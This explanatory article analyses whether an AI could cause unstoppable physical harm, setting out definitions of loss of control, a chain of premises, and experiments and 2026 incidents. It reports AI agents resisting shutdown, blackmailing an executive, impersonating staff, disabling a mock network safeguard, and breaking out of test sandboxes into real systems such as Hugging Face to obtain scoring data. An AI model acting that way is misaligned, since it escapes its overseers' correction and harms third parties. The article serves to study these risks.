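# Unstoppable AI in the physical world: how plausible such loss-of-control scenarios are and what they assume

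## What the claim says and the premises it needs

Unstoppable AI in the physical world is a loss-of-control scenario in which an autonomous AI system, acting outside any test or simulation, does large environmental or social damage and people cannot stop it. The worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener each raised it (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Specialists still disagree. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour. These two objections are about largely separate issues, AI capabilities and human oversight, which suggests that the claim combines several statements, any of which could be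 false even if the rest are true.

An AI model consists of a file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough compute, meaning processing hardware and time on it, can run the model. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a command line or a machine interface, often with little human oversight. Each copy of an agent runs on particular chips in a particular building. Cutting the power there stops that copy, but the same weights can run on other hardware. To stop an agent for good, people have to stop every running copy and keep the weights away from hardware that could start a new one.

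### Definitions of loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system, or several of them, and getting control back would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary ends the definition with "no clear path to regaining control", which differs slightly because an extremely costly path could still be a clear one. The glossary gives the full sense of the term, and a rogue AI is a system responsible for a loss of control in that sense. The name does not imply consciousness or malice.

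The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a broader definition of loss of control. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Loss of control is one of four risks that these developers must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The Code defines it as the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). This definition doesn't require the loss to last, so a model that ignored one stop command in fifty would arguably qualify, even if it stopped when the operator repeated the command.

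Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, prefers a scale to a single definition. Its team reviewed 130 works and drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, by the account in Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). In the full study, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, place those scenarios on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. They divide the result into three degrees:

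- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use to mark national-level events.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage or suffering, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, which in practice means human extinction.

Stix and colleagues warn that none of these boundaries is exact, and the axes of their graph run from 0 to 100 in arbitrary units, with economic impact as a proxy. The scale is still useful for comparing definitions. The one in the International AI Safety Report seems to cover bounded loss of control and anything more severe, while the EU Code's extends into deviation. A US bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 covers even milder cases, since its list includes a system that merely behaves contrary to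 its instructions. An outcome in which people survived but could never regain control would fall between the degrees. Stix and colleagues left such human disempowerment out of their study because of its uncertain nature.

In active loss of control, the system undermines human control, for instance by disabling oversight. Loss of control is passive when people hand over so much that they can no longer take it back, even if no system does anything hostile. The claim about unstoppable physical damage is mainly about active loss, but passive loss is also relevant because a society that relies heavily on a system will hesitate to switch it off. Barrett and colleagues also distinguish a quick, open takeover from a slow build-up of weaknesses that ends when some trigger arrives.

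All of this leaves the word "control" unexplained, a problem raised in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026). The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, disruption alone can make people lose control, even if no AI gains it. Control also comes in levels. Residents of a city without electricity have lost control of their lighting and lifts, while the country's government may be running much as before. Chin and colleagues also observe that writers often treat losing control of an AI system as if it meant losing the ability to shape the world, although it is not always clear how the first would lead to the second. Any claim about physical damage depends largely on explaining that step.

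### Three meanings of "cannot be stopped"

The plainest meaning of "unstoppable" is that nobody can switch the system off. This could be because copies run on machines that nobody has located, because the machines' owners are beyond the reach of any authority willing to act, or because the system defeats every attempt. This meaning corresponds to "impossible" in Bengio and colleagues' definition. Whether it could happen depends on facts about computers, networks and jurisdictions.

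"Cannot be stopped" can also mean that people could switch a system off but won't accept the consequences. Suppose a model balances a country's power grid and schedules its trains, and the country has let go the staff who once did both jobs. The off switch works and everyone knows where it is, but using it would mean weeks of blackouts and no trains, so no minister uses it. This case falls under the "extremely costly" half of the same definition, and passive loss of control leads directly to it. The obstacle is economic and political. It can be formidable, but people can still switch the system off, and they would if a disaster grew bad enough.

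Finally, switching the system off may no longer undo the harm. A long-lived gas, for example, stays in the atmosphere after the computers that arranged its production are shut down. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues use the term, is close to this meaning because it measures how hard the harm is to interrupt rather than how hard the system is to switch off. Even a system that was always easy to shut down can cause such harm if nobody shuts it down before the gas is released.

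An argument can switch between these meanings without anybody noticing. A pollutant may last for centuries even though people could have stopped it at its source, and a system that evades every shutdown attempt may do nothing irreversible.

### The premise chain

A premise chain is the sequence of conditions that must all hold for one route to unstoppable physical harm. The longest chain has six conditions and covers the case where a system starts under its developer's control and ends up doing vast damage on its own.

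| Premise | What has to be true | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance | The system acts to keep itself running when people try to stop or change it | Capability, together with a tendency to use it |
| Escape | It leaves its developer's hands and runs on compute that the developer does not control | Capability and access |
| Access to machinery | It can operate physical equipment, directly or through people who work for it | Access |
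| Survival without upkeep | Its hardware and power supply go on working after people stop maintaining them | Capability, industrial as much as intellectual |
| Scale of damage | The equipment within its reach can do harm on a very large scale | Capability, within physical limits |
| Failure of the human response | People do not notice, agree or act in time | Human response |

The categories in the right-hand column are close to the three conditions for loss of control that Bengio and colleagues name: sufficient capabilities, a harmful propensity, and a deployment environment that offers the opportunity. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way. It belongs with resistance because a system able to evade shutdown may never do so. The environment condition covers how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI system has to the outside world, and what it has permission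 to do. An agent that administers cloud computing can create new computing resources or copy out model weights, while a customer-service chatbot built on the same model lacks that opportunity.

Developers raise capability with each new model, and nobody can predict the result exactly. Access comes largely from people, for example when a utility connects an agent to its industrial control systems, the computers that operate pumps, breakers, valves and turbines. An agent can also widen its own access by breaking into systems or persuading staff, so access partly depends on capability. Other premises are linked too. For example, a system that escapes unnoticed has already defeated part of the human response. Because the six premises are not independent, their number alone doesn't show how probable they are together.

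Escape by itself does little harm. The House of Lords Library points out that the impact of losing control would depend on the system's powers and objectives. If a runaway agent controls nothing important, the main harm is the cost of the servers it uses.

Some routes also don't need every link in the chain. Apollo Research describes a "state of vulnerability", in which at least one highly advanced system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and permissions that a single trigger could cause bounded or strict loss of control. It says systems may reach this state by exploiting weaknesses to expand their own access, or people may create it by deliberately installing capable systems in high-stakes places and giving them broad permissions. In the second case, the system doesn't have to escape, because its owners have already supplied the machinery. The trigger could be misalignment,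 meaning goals that conflict with what people intend, or a malfunction.

Apollo Research considers such a state likely unless governments and companies manage the pressures towards it. It argues that a trigger would then probably follow at some point, because nobody can certify in advance that a complex system will never fail. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since an unlikely failure becomes likely given enough opportunities. But the conclusion depends on describing the state as one in which a single trigger is enough for disaster. It also needs two separate premises, that real institutions would let such a state develop and that they would fail to contain the result. Stix and colleagues do not estimate how likely any specific scenario is.

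### RAND's four requirements

RAND, an American research organisation, published a study of AI and human extinction in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change as possible means. They defined extinction as the death of every human being, which excluded global catastrophes and the collapse of society. They studied whether an AI could cause extinction but not whether it would try. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not completely out of the question.

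The team concluded that such an AI would fail unless it met four conditions. It must aim to cause extinction. It must gain control over the key physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching nuclear weapons or the infrastructure of chemical manufacturing. It must persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough. And it must be able to keep operating without humans, because the killing would have to continue after society had begun to collapse.

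Two of these match links in the chain almost exactly. Control of key physical systems corresponds to access to machinery, and carrying on without humans corresponds to survival without upkeep. The requirement to persuade and hide spans several links, because persuaded people can help the AI escape or operate equipment for it, and concealment can cause the human response to fail. RAND's list omits scale of damage because that was what the team was investigating.

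The two accounts differ mainly on whether the system must have the objective of causing harm. The premise chain does not require this. An agent might resist shutdown because it cannot finish a task once it is off, and do damage as a side effect. Vermeer writes that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which makes a harmful objective necessary for extinction. Smaller disasters could happen without one.

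In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory argues that an AI could take as long as it liked, rather than having to wage a hard and hurried campaign, because people who have lost control will probably not get it back. The AI could order some people to kill others, or have a small number build weapons on a false pretext. In this account, the human response fails completely before the AI acquires the physical means to cause extinction. If that failure is granted, extinction does look easier than in RAND's account, but the difficulty then lies in bringing the failure about. The AI would also need chips and power stations that last as long as its plan. Human labour could keep them going, but the AI would then depend on the people it means to eliminate, and would have to replace their labour before killing them all.

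### A city blackout and human extinction

Suppose a utility lets an agent operate the breakers that feed a city, and one winter evening the agent opens them by mistake. The power is off for a day, until crews close the breakers by hand, and some people die. This scenario assumes little beyond the agent's access to machinery. The damage is confined to the city, the utility's staff maintain the agent's servers, and the agent neither escapes nor resists anyone. People only have to fail to restore power within the first cold hours. The agent need not even have malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, since, as Barrett and colleagues point out, a system can become hazardous even when each AI component operates exactly as its developers trained it. On Apollo Research's scale, the event is a deviation, or a bounded loss of control if the losses pass the national threshold.

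To make the same blackout unstoppable, the agent would have to reopen the breakers each time crews closed them, prevent the crews from disconnecting it, and run somewhere the utility could not reach. This version assumes resistance, escape and a failed human response, although the harm is still a blackout in one city.

Extinction requires every step in the scenario to hold, and for far longer. Communities would isolate themselves, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The system would have to find them when humans no longer ran the power grid and factories that had kept its hardware running.

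## Whether a system would resist being stopped

The first premise in the chain is that a system would resist being stopped. Researchers who take this seriously argue that a system may avoid shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off. They mostly agree that a computer program has no fear of death, and that no developer sets out to give a language model the drive to stay alive that evolution gave animals. The lack of such a drive makes resistance look doubtful, but their argument doesn't depend on one.

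### Shutdown as an obstacle to the task

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) considered a chess-playing robot whose only goal is to win games. It can't win games while unplugged, so if it can foresee being unplugged and do something about it, its goal gives it a reason to. Omohundro expected even this robot to resist unless its designers took special care. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) extended the argument to almost any goal that concerns the future. He describes self-preservation as a convergent instrumental value, meaning that systems with very different goals would have reason to preserve themselves as a means to those goals.

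A system would resist being stopped only if it chooses actions by their expected results, its predictions cover its own shutdown, and it has some way to interfere. Its goal must also give little or no weight to obedience. A delivery robot that gets ten points for each parcel and a thousand for halting on command will halt. If the robot's goal ends at five o'clock, that goal gives it no reason to stay on until six.

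Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, proved in a mathematical model that the best plan for most possible goals avoids shutdown, because shutdown leads to one outcome while staying on keeps many available. If ten end states are equally reachable and one of them is "off", a goal drawn at random ranks "off" first only one time in ten. But nobody trains a model by drawing its goal at random, so little about any particular system follows from the theorem. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also used random desires and got a weaker result, finding a bias towards choices that keep options open but no general bias towards self-preservation.

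### The off-switch game

Could a machine have a reason to leave its off switch alone? Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when it would. Their machine tries to maximise U, the value of its action to a human, but it doesn't know exactly what U is. It has three options:

- It can act at once. This is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the machine considers possible.
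- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the switch. A human who knows U will allow the action if U is positive and press the switch if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)].

The machine therefore gains by deferring when E[max(U,0)] exceeds max(E[U],0). The first quantity is never smaller, because max(U,0) is always at least as large as both U and 0. It is strictly larger whenever the machine gives some probability to a good result and some to a bad one.

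Suppose a machine at a waterworks must decide whether to flush a main overnight. It assigns a 60% probability to the flush clearing some contamination, worth +10, and 40% to the flush leaving a hospital without water, worth −10. Flushing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the engineer on duty knows which outcome would follow and would block the harmful one, leaving the decision to the engineer is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, or 4 more.

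But engineers make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong call with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 40%, waiting is worth only 2, the same as acting at once. The table shows the same calculation for a more confident machine.

| Probability the machine gives to a good result | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Gain | Human error rate at which the gain vanishes |
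|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, the machine gains by deferring only while the human is wrong less often than the machine would be if it went ahead. A machine that is certain has nothing to learn from the human, and if it expects any human error, it expects to do worse by deferring. Omohundro's chess robot is in roughly this position, because its goal is fixed and it treats nothing a person does as information about what the goal should have been.

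Uncertainty about what people value doesn't help if the machine is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a programmer's error in the machine's model of those values can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The machine then defers on questions its designers anticipated but is confident in a wrong answer to one they missed. Today's language models don't explicitly make these calculations, so the game is a better guide to what designers should aim for than to how existing models will behave.

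### The shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has run the best-known experiments on whether models resist shutdown. In the basic design, a model works through a few easy maths problems on a computer it operates. Partway through, it receives a notice that the computer will shut down when the model asks for the next problem. The model can allow the shutdown and leave the remaining problems undone, or it can disable the shutdown mechanism.

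In the first published results, from May 2025, Palisade explicitly told each model to allow the shutdown and ran it 100 times. OpenAI's codex-mini sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 12 runs, o3 in 7 and o4-mini in 1. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) then expanded the work to more than 100,000 runs on 13 models. Several models never or almost never resisted, but one resisted in 97% of runs under one set of instructions.

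In Palisade's later study, *Shutdown Resistance on Robots* (2026), the language model Grok 4 controlled a robot dog on patrol, and a person pressed a large button marked as the dog's off switch. The model interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 runs on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Ten runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the experiment shows that the behaviour can carry over from a command line to a physical robot. A person could still have stopped the dog by removing its battery.

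Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a more mundane explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), which is that the models had received two conflicting instructions and misjudged which one mattered more. They reran Palisade's test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning, in which it treated the maths problems as its main job and the shutdown as an obstacle. When they changed the instructions to say that allowing shutdown took priority over the problems, the resistance disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini.

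That seems right for the models they tested, but it doesn't cover every case. Palisade also tried clearer instructions and found that they reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it in every model. It persisted most in Grok 4. Two findings fit the ambiguity explanation poorly. Models resisted more often when told that they would never run again after the shutdown, although this doesn't change how many maths problems are left. They also disobeyed more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions, even though developers train models to prioritise those instructions. Palisade suspects that the resistance comes from training, because reinforcement learning on maths and programming problems rewards a model for getting the answer, and models often do that by getting round obstacles.

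*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study, tested how models respond to a threat of replacement rather than an immediate shutdown. Models handling email at an invented company discovered that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. Many models resorted to blackmail under threat of replacement even in versions where the company's plans did not conflict with their assigned goal. Anthropic's researchers deliberately designed the scenario to leave the models few other options.

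### An impossible task and a live website

Those models all date from 2025. Two experiments in October 2026 used newer models to study the related question of what an agent does when it can't complete its task and has orders not to give up.

Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, ran the more alarming test. Its agents had to fetch the official answers to ten problems from FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's set of very hard maths problems, but the ten problems did not exist. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* puts the number of agents at 80. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, their instructions repeated that they must never stop or give up, and the model's built-in safeguards stayed on. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs maintains it never asked the agents to break into anything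 or pose as anyone.

On 20 October about 40 agents began searching Epoch AI's live website for administrators' login details and private evaluation records. Epoch AI's staff noticed the traffic and opened a hotline where the agents could write to them. Within three hours the agents had sent 487 messages there and 36,411 requests to a decoy that Epoch AI had set up. In some messages they posed as real Epoch AI employees, and in others as engineers or auditors who needed the data. The Russian technology site AndreyEx gives a detailed chronology.

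Trajectory Labs found out by reading its agents' transcripts, told Epoch AI the next morning and moved the experiment to a local copy of the site. By 23 October some agents had recognised the copy and reached the real site again. Trajectory Labs blocked their route, but an agent found another. The company then blocked all direct connections, but one agent still obtained the site's public pages through an outside service. Agents also exchanged advice on a makeshift message board that nobody had given them.

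Epoch AI agreed to further runs from 26 October in which agents could reach its public site, and the agents sent the decoy more than 65,000 requests. Trajectory Labs finally cut the agents off from the internet and placed in the test environment a mock safeguard that supposedly controlled the network block. The agents disabled it in all three completed runs, although this did not give them internet access. The company suspended all its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

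Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events that month and states that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI could not confirm which model was involved. Only Trajectory Labs identified it as Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest large model. Trajectory Labs admits that it started without Epoch AI's permission and with too few precautions.

The agents came closest to resisting shutdown when they removed the mock safeguard, a control that stood between them and their task. But that safeguard was a network block, not an off switch, and Trajectory Labs could suspend the experiment when it decided to. The case adds evidence of persistence to Palisade's results. An agent in the maths test had to get past one obstacle, once, while these agents met a new obstacle every few days, and some of them got round each one.

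### Are the tests too contrived?

It is unsurprising that an agent ordered never to stop kept running. Critics can raise a similar objection to the other experiments, since Palisade put the off switch within the model's reach and Anthropic supplied the blackmail material. Testers often remove protections as well. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, evaluates models with some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains. A model may also notice that it is being tested. In Anthropic's study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This suggests that an artificial setting can make a model look safer than it is, which weakens the critics' objection.

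Ordinary users also tell AI systems to do whatever it takes to finish a task. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, published an experiment in which six models acted as assistants to a woman who had missed the deadline for a £350 train refund. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* quotes her instruction: "Try everything possible to get it done, I don't care what it takes". People write sentences like that every day without meaning them literally.

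Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of one member of parliament. Claude Fable 5.1 found a private email about the illness of the customer's mother, told five organisations about the illness and wrongly gave it as the reason the claim was late. When the bank asked for identification, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the customer could not provide it. Claude Opus 5.5 sent eight messages in 12 simulated weeks. None of the six models got the money back.

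This test is limited because each model had only one run and another AI model wrote all the replies. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) adds that the test software automatically prompted the agents to continue after each session, which could explain some of their persistence. The range from 8 to 187 messages still shows that the same careless order can produce very different behaviour.

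Some agents stop after exceeding their limits. In a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies, apparently because it mistook them for part of the test. Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026) reports that, according to Google's vice president of security engineering, Gemini stopped in all three cases. This is Google's own account, and Google didn't disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it.

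The experiments can't show how often agents would resist being stopped in everyday use, because that depends on how often they receive bad orders as well as on how they respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people start a million agent tasks a day and that one in 10,000 contains a conflict between finishing and stopping. If agents resisted in 7% of those, as o3 did in Palisade's first test, there would be seven cases a day, and almost all of them would end when somebody closed a program.

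### Persistence and lasting aims

An agent that persists at a task keeps going until it finishes or someone withdraws the task. A lasting aim to escape control would remain after the task ended and affect unrelated work. An agent with such an aim might, for example, comply with a shutdown today to keep people's trust for later. Persistence and a lasting aim can look identical in a single run, so researchers can better distinguish them by changing the instructions or withdrawing the task.

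Most of the evidence points to persistence with a task. The Google DeepMind result is the clearest, since one sentence about priorities made the resistance disappear. A real incident in July 2026 looks similar. OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and their main purpose seems to have been to understand how their test was scored, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI also calls their actions a by-product of attempts to solve the test. Glyn Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects that talk of agents "going rogue" is a form of anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. That is a fair criticism of the word in its popular sense, but persistence can still do a lot of damage.

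Some results are harder to explain. In Anthropic's tests, models resorted to blackmail under a threat of replacement alone, and in Palisade's, models resisted shutdown more when it meant they would never run again. These models learned from human writing, much of it about characters who fight to survive, and may have been imitating those characters. A model that is only imitating self-preservation could still disable an off switch.

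The incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 is also hard to classify. After a reset of its context, the working text that a model can see, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. Hindustan Times reports that the agent never ran them and sent no email. An agent with hidden aims might copy email secretly, but OpenAI suspects, without being certain, that the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers plant in the material an agent reads. The agent did not try to prevent a shutdown, and scripts it never ran are weak evidence of any plan.

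For the premise chain, the difference matters most over long periods. An agent pursuing a refund has no reason to resist being stopped once the money arrives or the customer gives up, and people can often end its resistance by changing the order, provided the new order reaches it. To escape, spread and last for years, an agent would need an aim that still applied years later. A standing task could provide one without any hostility. For example, an agent that keeps a city's water flowing never finishes its job, so it keeps the same instrumental reason to avoid shutdown, unless its designers have made stopping on command part of the job.

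## Getting out of the developer's hands and staying in operation

However persistent an agent is, its developer can stop it by ending the process that runs it, as long as that process is on the developer's own chips. The escape premise is that the system gets beyond this point. News reports use "escape" for three quite different events:

- Outside action: an agent breaks into or operates other people's systems while the model still runs on its developer's hardware.
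- Weight escape: a copy of the model's weights ends up somewhere the developer does not control.
- Independent operation: copies of the model run on outside hardware and earn enough money, or seize enough compute, to keep running.

In outside action, the agent acts on other systems but still runs in its developer's data centre. If the developer switches off the chips it runs on, everything the agent controls elsewhere goes idle, except any ordinary programs it has left behind. Developers lose this off switch in a weight escape, when the model's weights are copied to computers they don't control. They never have one for models whose weights are public, because nobody can recall a file that anyone may download.

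An AI that can act outside its developer's systems may still be unable to copy its own weights. A language model cannot normally read its weights, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out, so an agent must reach the file where they are stored to copy them. An agent in a security test usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computer that exchanges text with the separate servers holding the weights. Getting out of the sandbox may give the agent access to the internet but not to that file.

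The file is also large. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Sending the file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, it takes more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice.

### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case began while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and could fetch software only through an internal package server. The set included 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and ExploitGym's creators believe that many of these are impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed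 with each other were among those 198.

Warning signs appeared well before July. On 8 May an agent that couldn't complete a training task tried and failed to break through the package server to the internet. Within days, agents were leaving each other notes on the server, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. A month later agents took administrator control of the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym but did not discover the takeover, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The server failed under the agents' traffic on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered the takeover when it investigated the next day. It took the server offline, fixed the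 flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July.

The agents had a new message board on the replacement server within about a day. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched joined the board and sent over 70,000 messages and files, according to METR. Its staff investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

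On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them on the board. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to disclose private files. By the afternoon another agent was running its own commands there, and within 13 hours agents had administrator access across several groups of Hugging Face's machines. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions in a timeline quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026).

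Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand the scoring, and its view is probably more reliable because it had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. The agents worked out how to produce correct answers on the first night, but held back because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI used no such scorer, so they could have had full marks two days before any of them accessed Hugging Face's systems.

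The attack ended in two steps. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the main coordinators. METR thinks some outside process killed them, since there was no sign that they were about to run out of budget at the same time. On 13 July Hugging Face locked out the rest. One of those agents took the error messages to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait.

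| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet from training runs | An OpenAI team, around the same time |
| 26 June | Took administrator control of the package server | OpenAI, on 5 July; the alert about network scanning on 27 June had not revealed it |
| 4 July | Overloaded the package server | OpenAI, which took the server offline on 5 July |
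| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI pieced this together only after the breach |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI, the same day; it linked the two cases on 20 July |

Hugging Face, the victim, responded much faster than OpenAI, the developer. It shut the agents out about two days after the first private files leaked, although it didn't know who was attacking. OpenAI took 12 days from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July to work out that its own models might be responsible, and by then the attack had been over for a week. The discovery also depended on luck, because the alert on 19 July was about something else, and the responders who followed it up found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

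Hugging Face used AI to both detect and analyze the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that commercial models would not process the attack records because their safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, and finished in hours what would usually take days.

All of this was outside action. The agents are known to have taken credentials, private data and source code, including one 731-megabyte file. A terabyte of weights would be about 1,400 times the size of that file. The way the attack faded also fits with outside action, because it lost its coordinators as soon as their runs on OpenAI's hardware ended.

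The agents did show a kind of persistence that didn't require copying weights. About ten hours after the message board began, the agent that had started it passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a larger budget. The new agent then coordinated hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator control of the package server. No agent had to keep running from one episode to the next, because the notes and keys stayed in place and OpenAI kept starting new agents that could find them.

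Cleanup took time even on OpenAI's own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas used for messages. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down everything running models from the research model's family, but on 29 July they found another version still running with little traffic. OpenAI moved the weights to restricted storage.

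Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the episode a loss of control, the Hindustan Times reports. The term fits in the EU Code's milder sense, since for a time OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents. It does not fit in the full sense, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control and took it. OpenAI also reports that giving the models its normal product instructions can make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test, but that result is preliminary and comes from the company with the most to gain from it. One of the independent investigators, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

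### Other agents that reached real systems

Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026, all in tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. According to the Hindustan Times, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried and failed to abort its run, then read personal details of someone who used an outside system. Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the similarly named fictional one it was meant to attack, then copied data about the company's users and erased some records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its test before it stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real computers then installed.

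Of these, the package is the most relevant to escape, because ending the Mythos 5 run would not have removed it from other people's computers once it was installed. But the package was an ordinary program with fixed instructions, and it did not contain a model. Its victims could delete it like any other malicious software.

In May, in the incident described earlier, Google's Gemini entered the websites of three real companies. CNN's Egan reports in *Godfather of AI* that Meta disclosed in August that one of its agents had hacked into another organisation's systems. The same week, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's most advanced model had, without prompting, used fake identities to deceive real people and tried to plant malicious code. Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 social engineering actions that the institute recorded, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two. These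 are all cases of outside action too, although an agent would also need to be able to deceive people with invented identities to open accounts and rent computers.

An older case comes closer to an agent earning the money to run itself. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent model from the Chinese company Alibaba, noted unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and to open a connection from inside the network to an outside server. Mining uses computing power to earn digital money, so this was an attempt to turn a developer's chips into income. That income would hardly have supported an escaped model, because mining on ordinary AI chips typically earns much less than it costs to rent them, and is worthwhile mainly when somebody else pays for the computing.

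The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. It uses "loss of control" in a mild sense, and the number of reported incidents also rises when more people run agents or start looking for misbehaviour. When Microsoft, the US aviation authority and JPMorgan Chase had outages in November, the US homeland security secretary went further than such reports and passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was behind the outages. Investigators instead found a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*.

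### Tests of autonomous replication

In autonomous replication, an AI system sets up working copies of itself without human help. Researchers can test the stages of this process separately. The best-known set of tests is RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, obtaining the model's weights, installing them on new compute and keeping the copy running for a long time.

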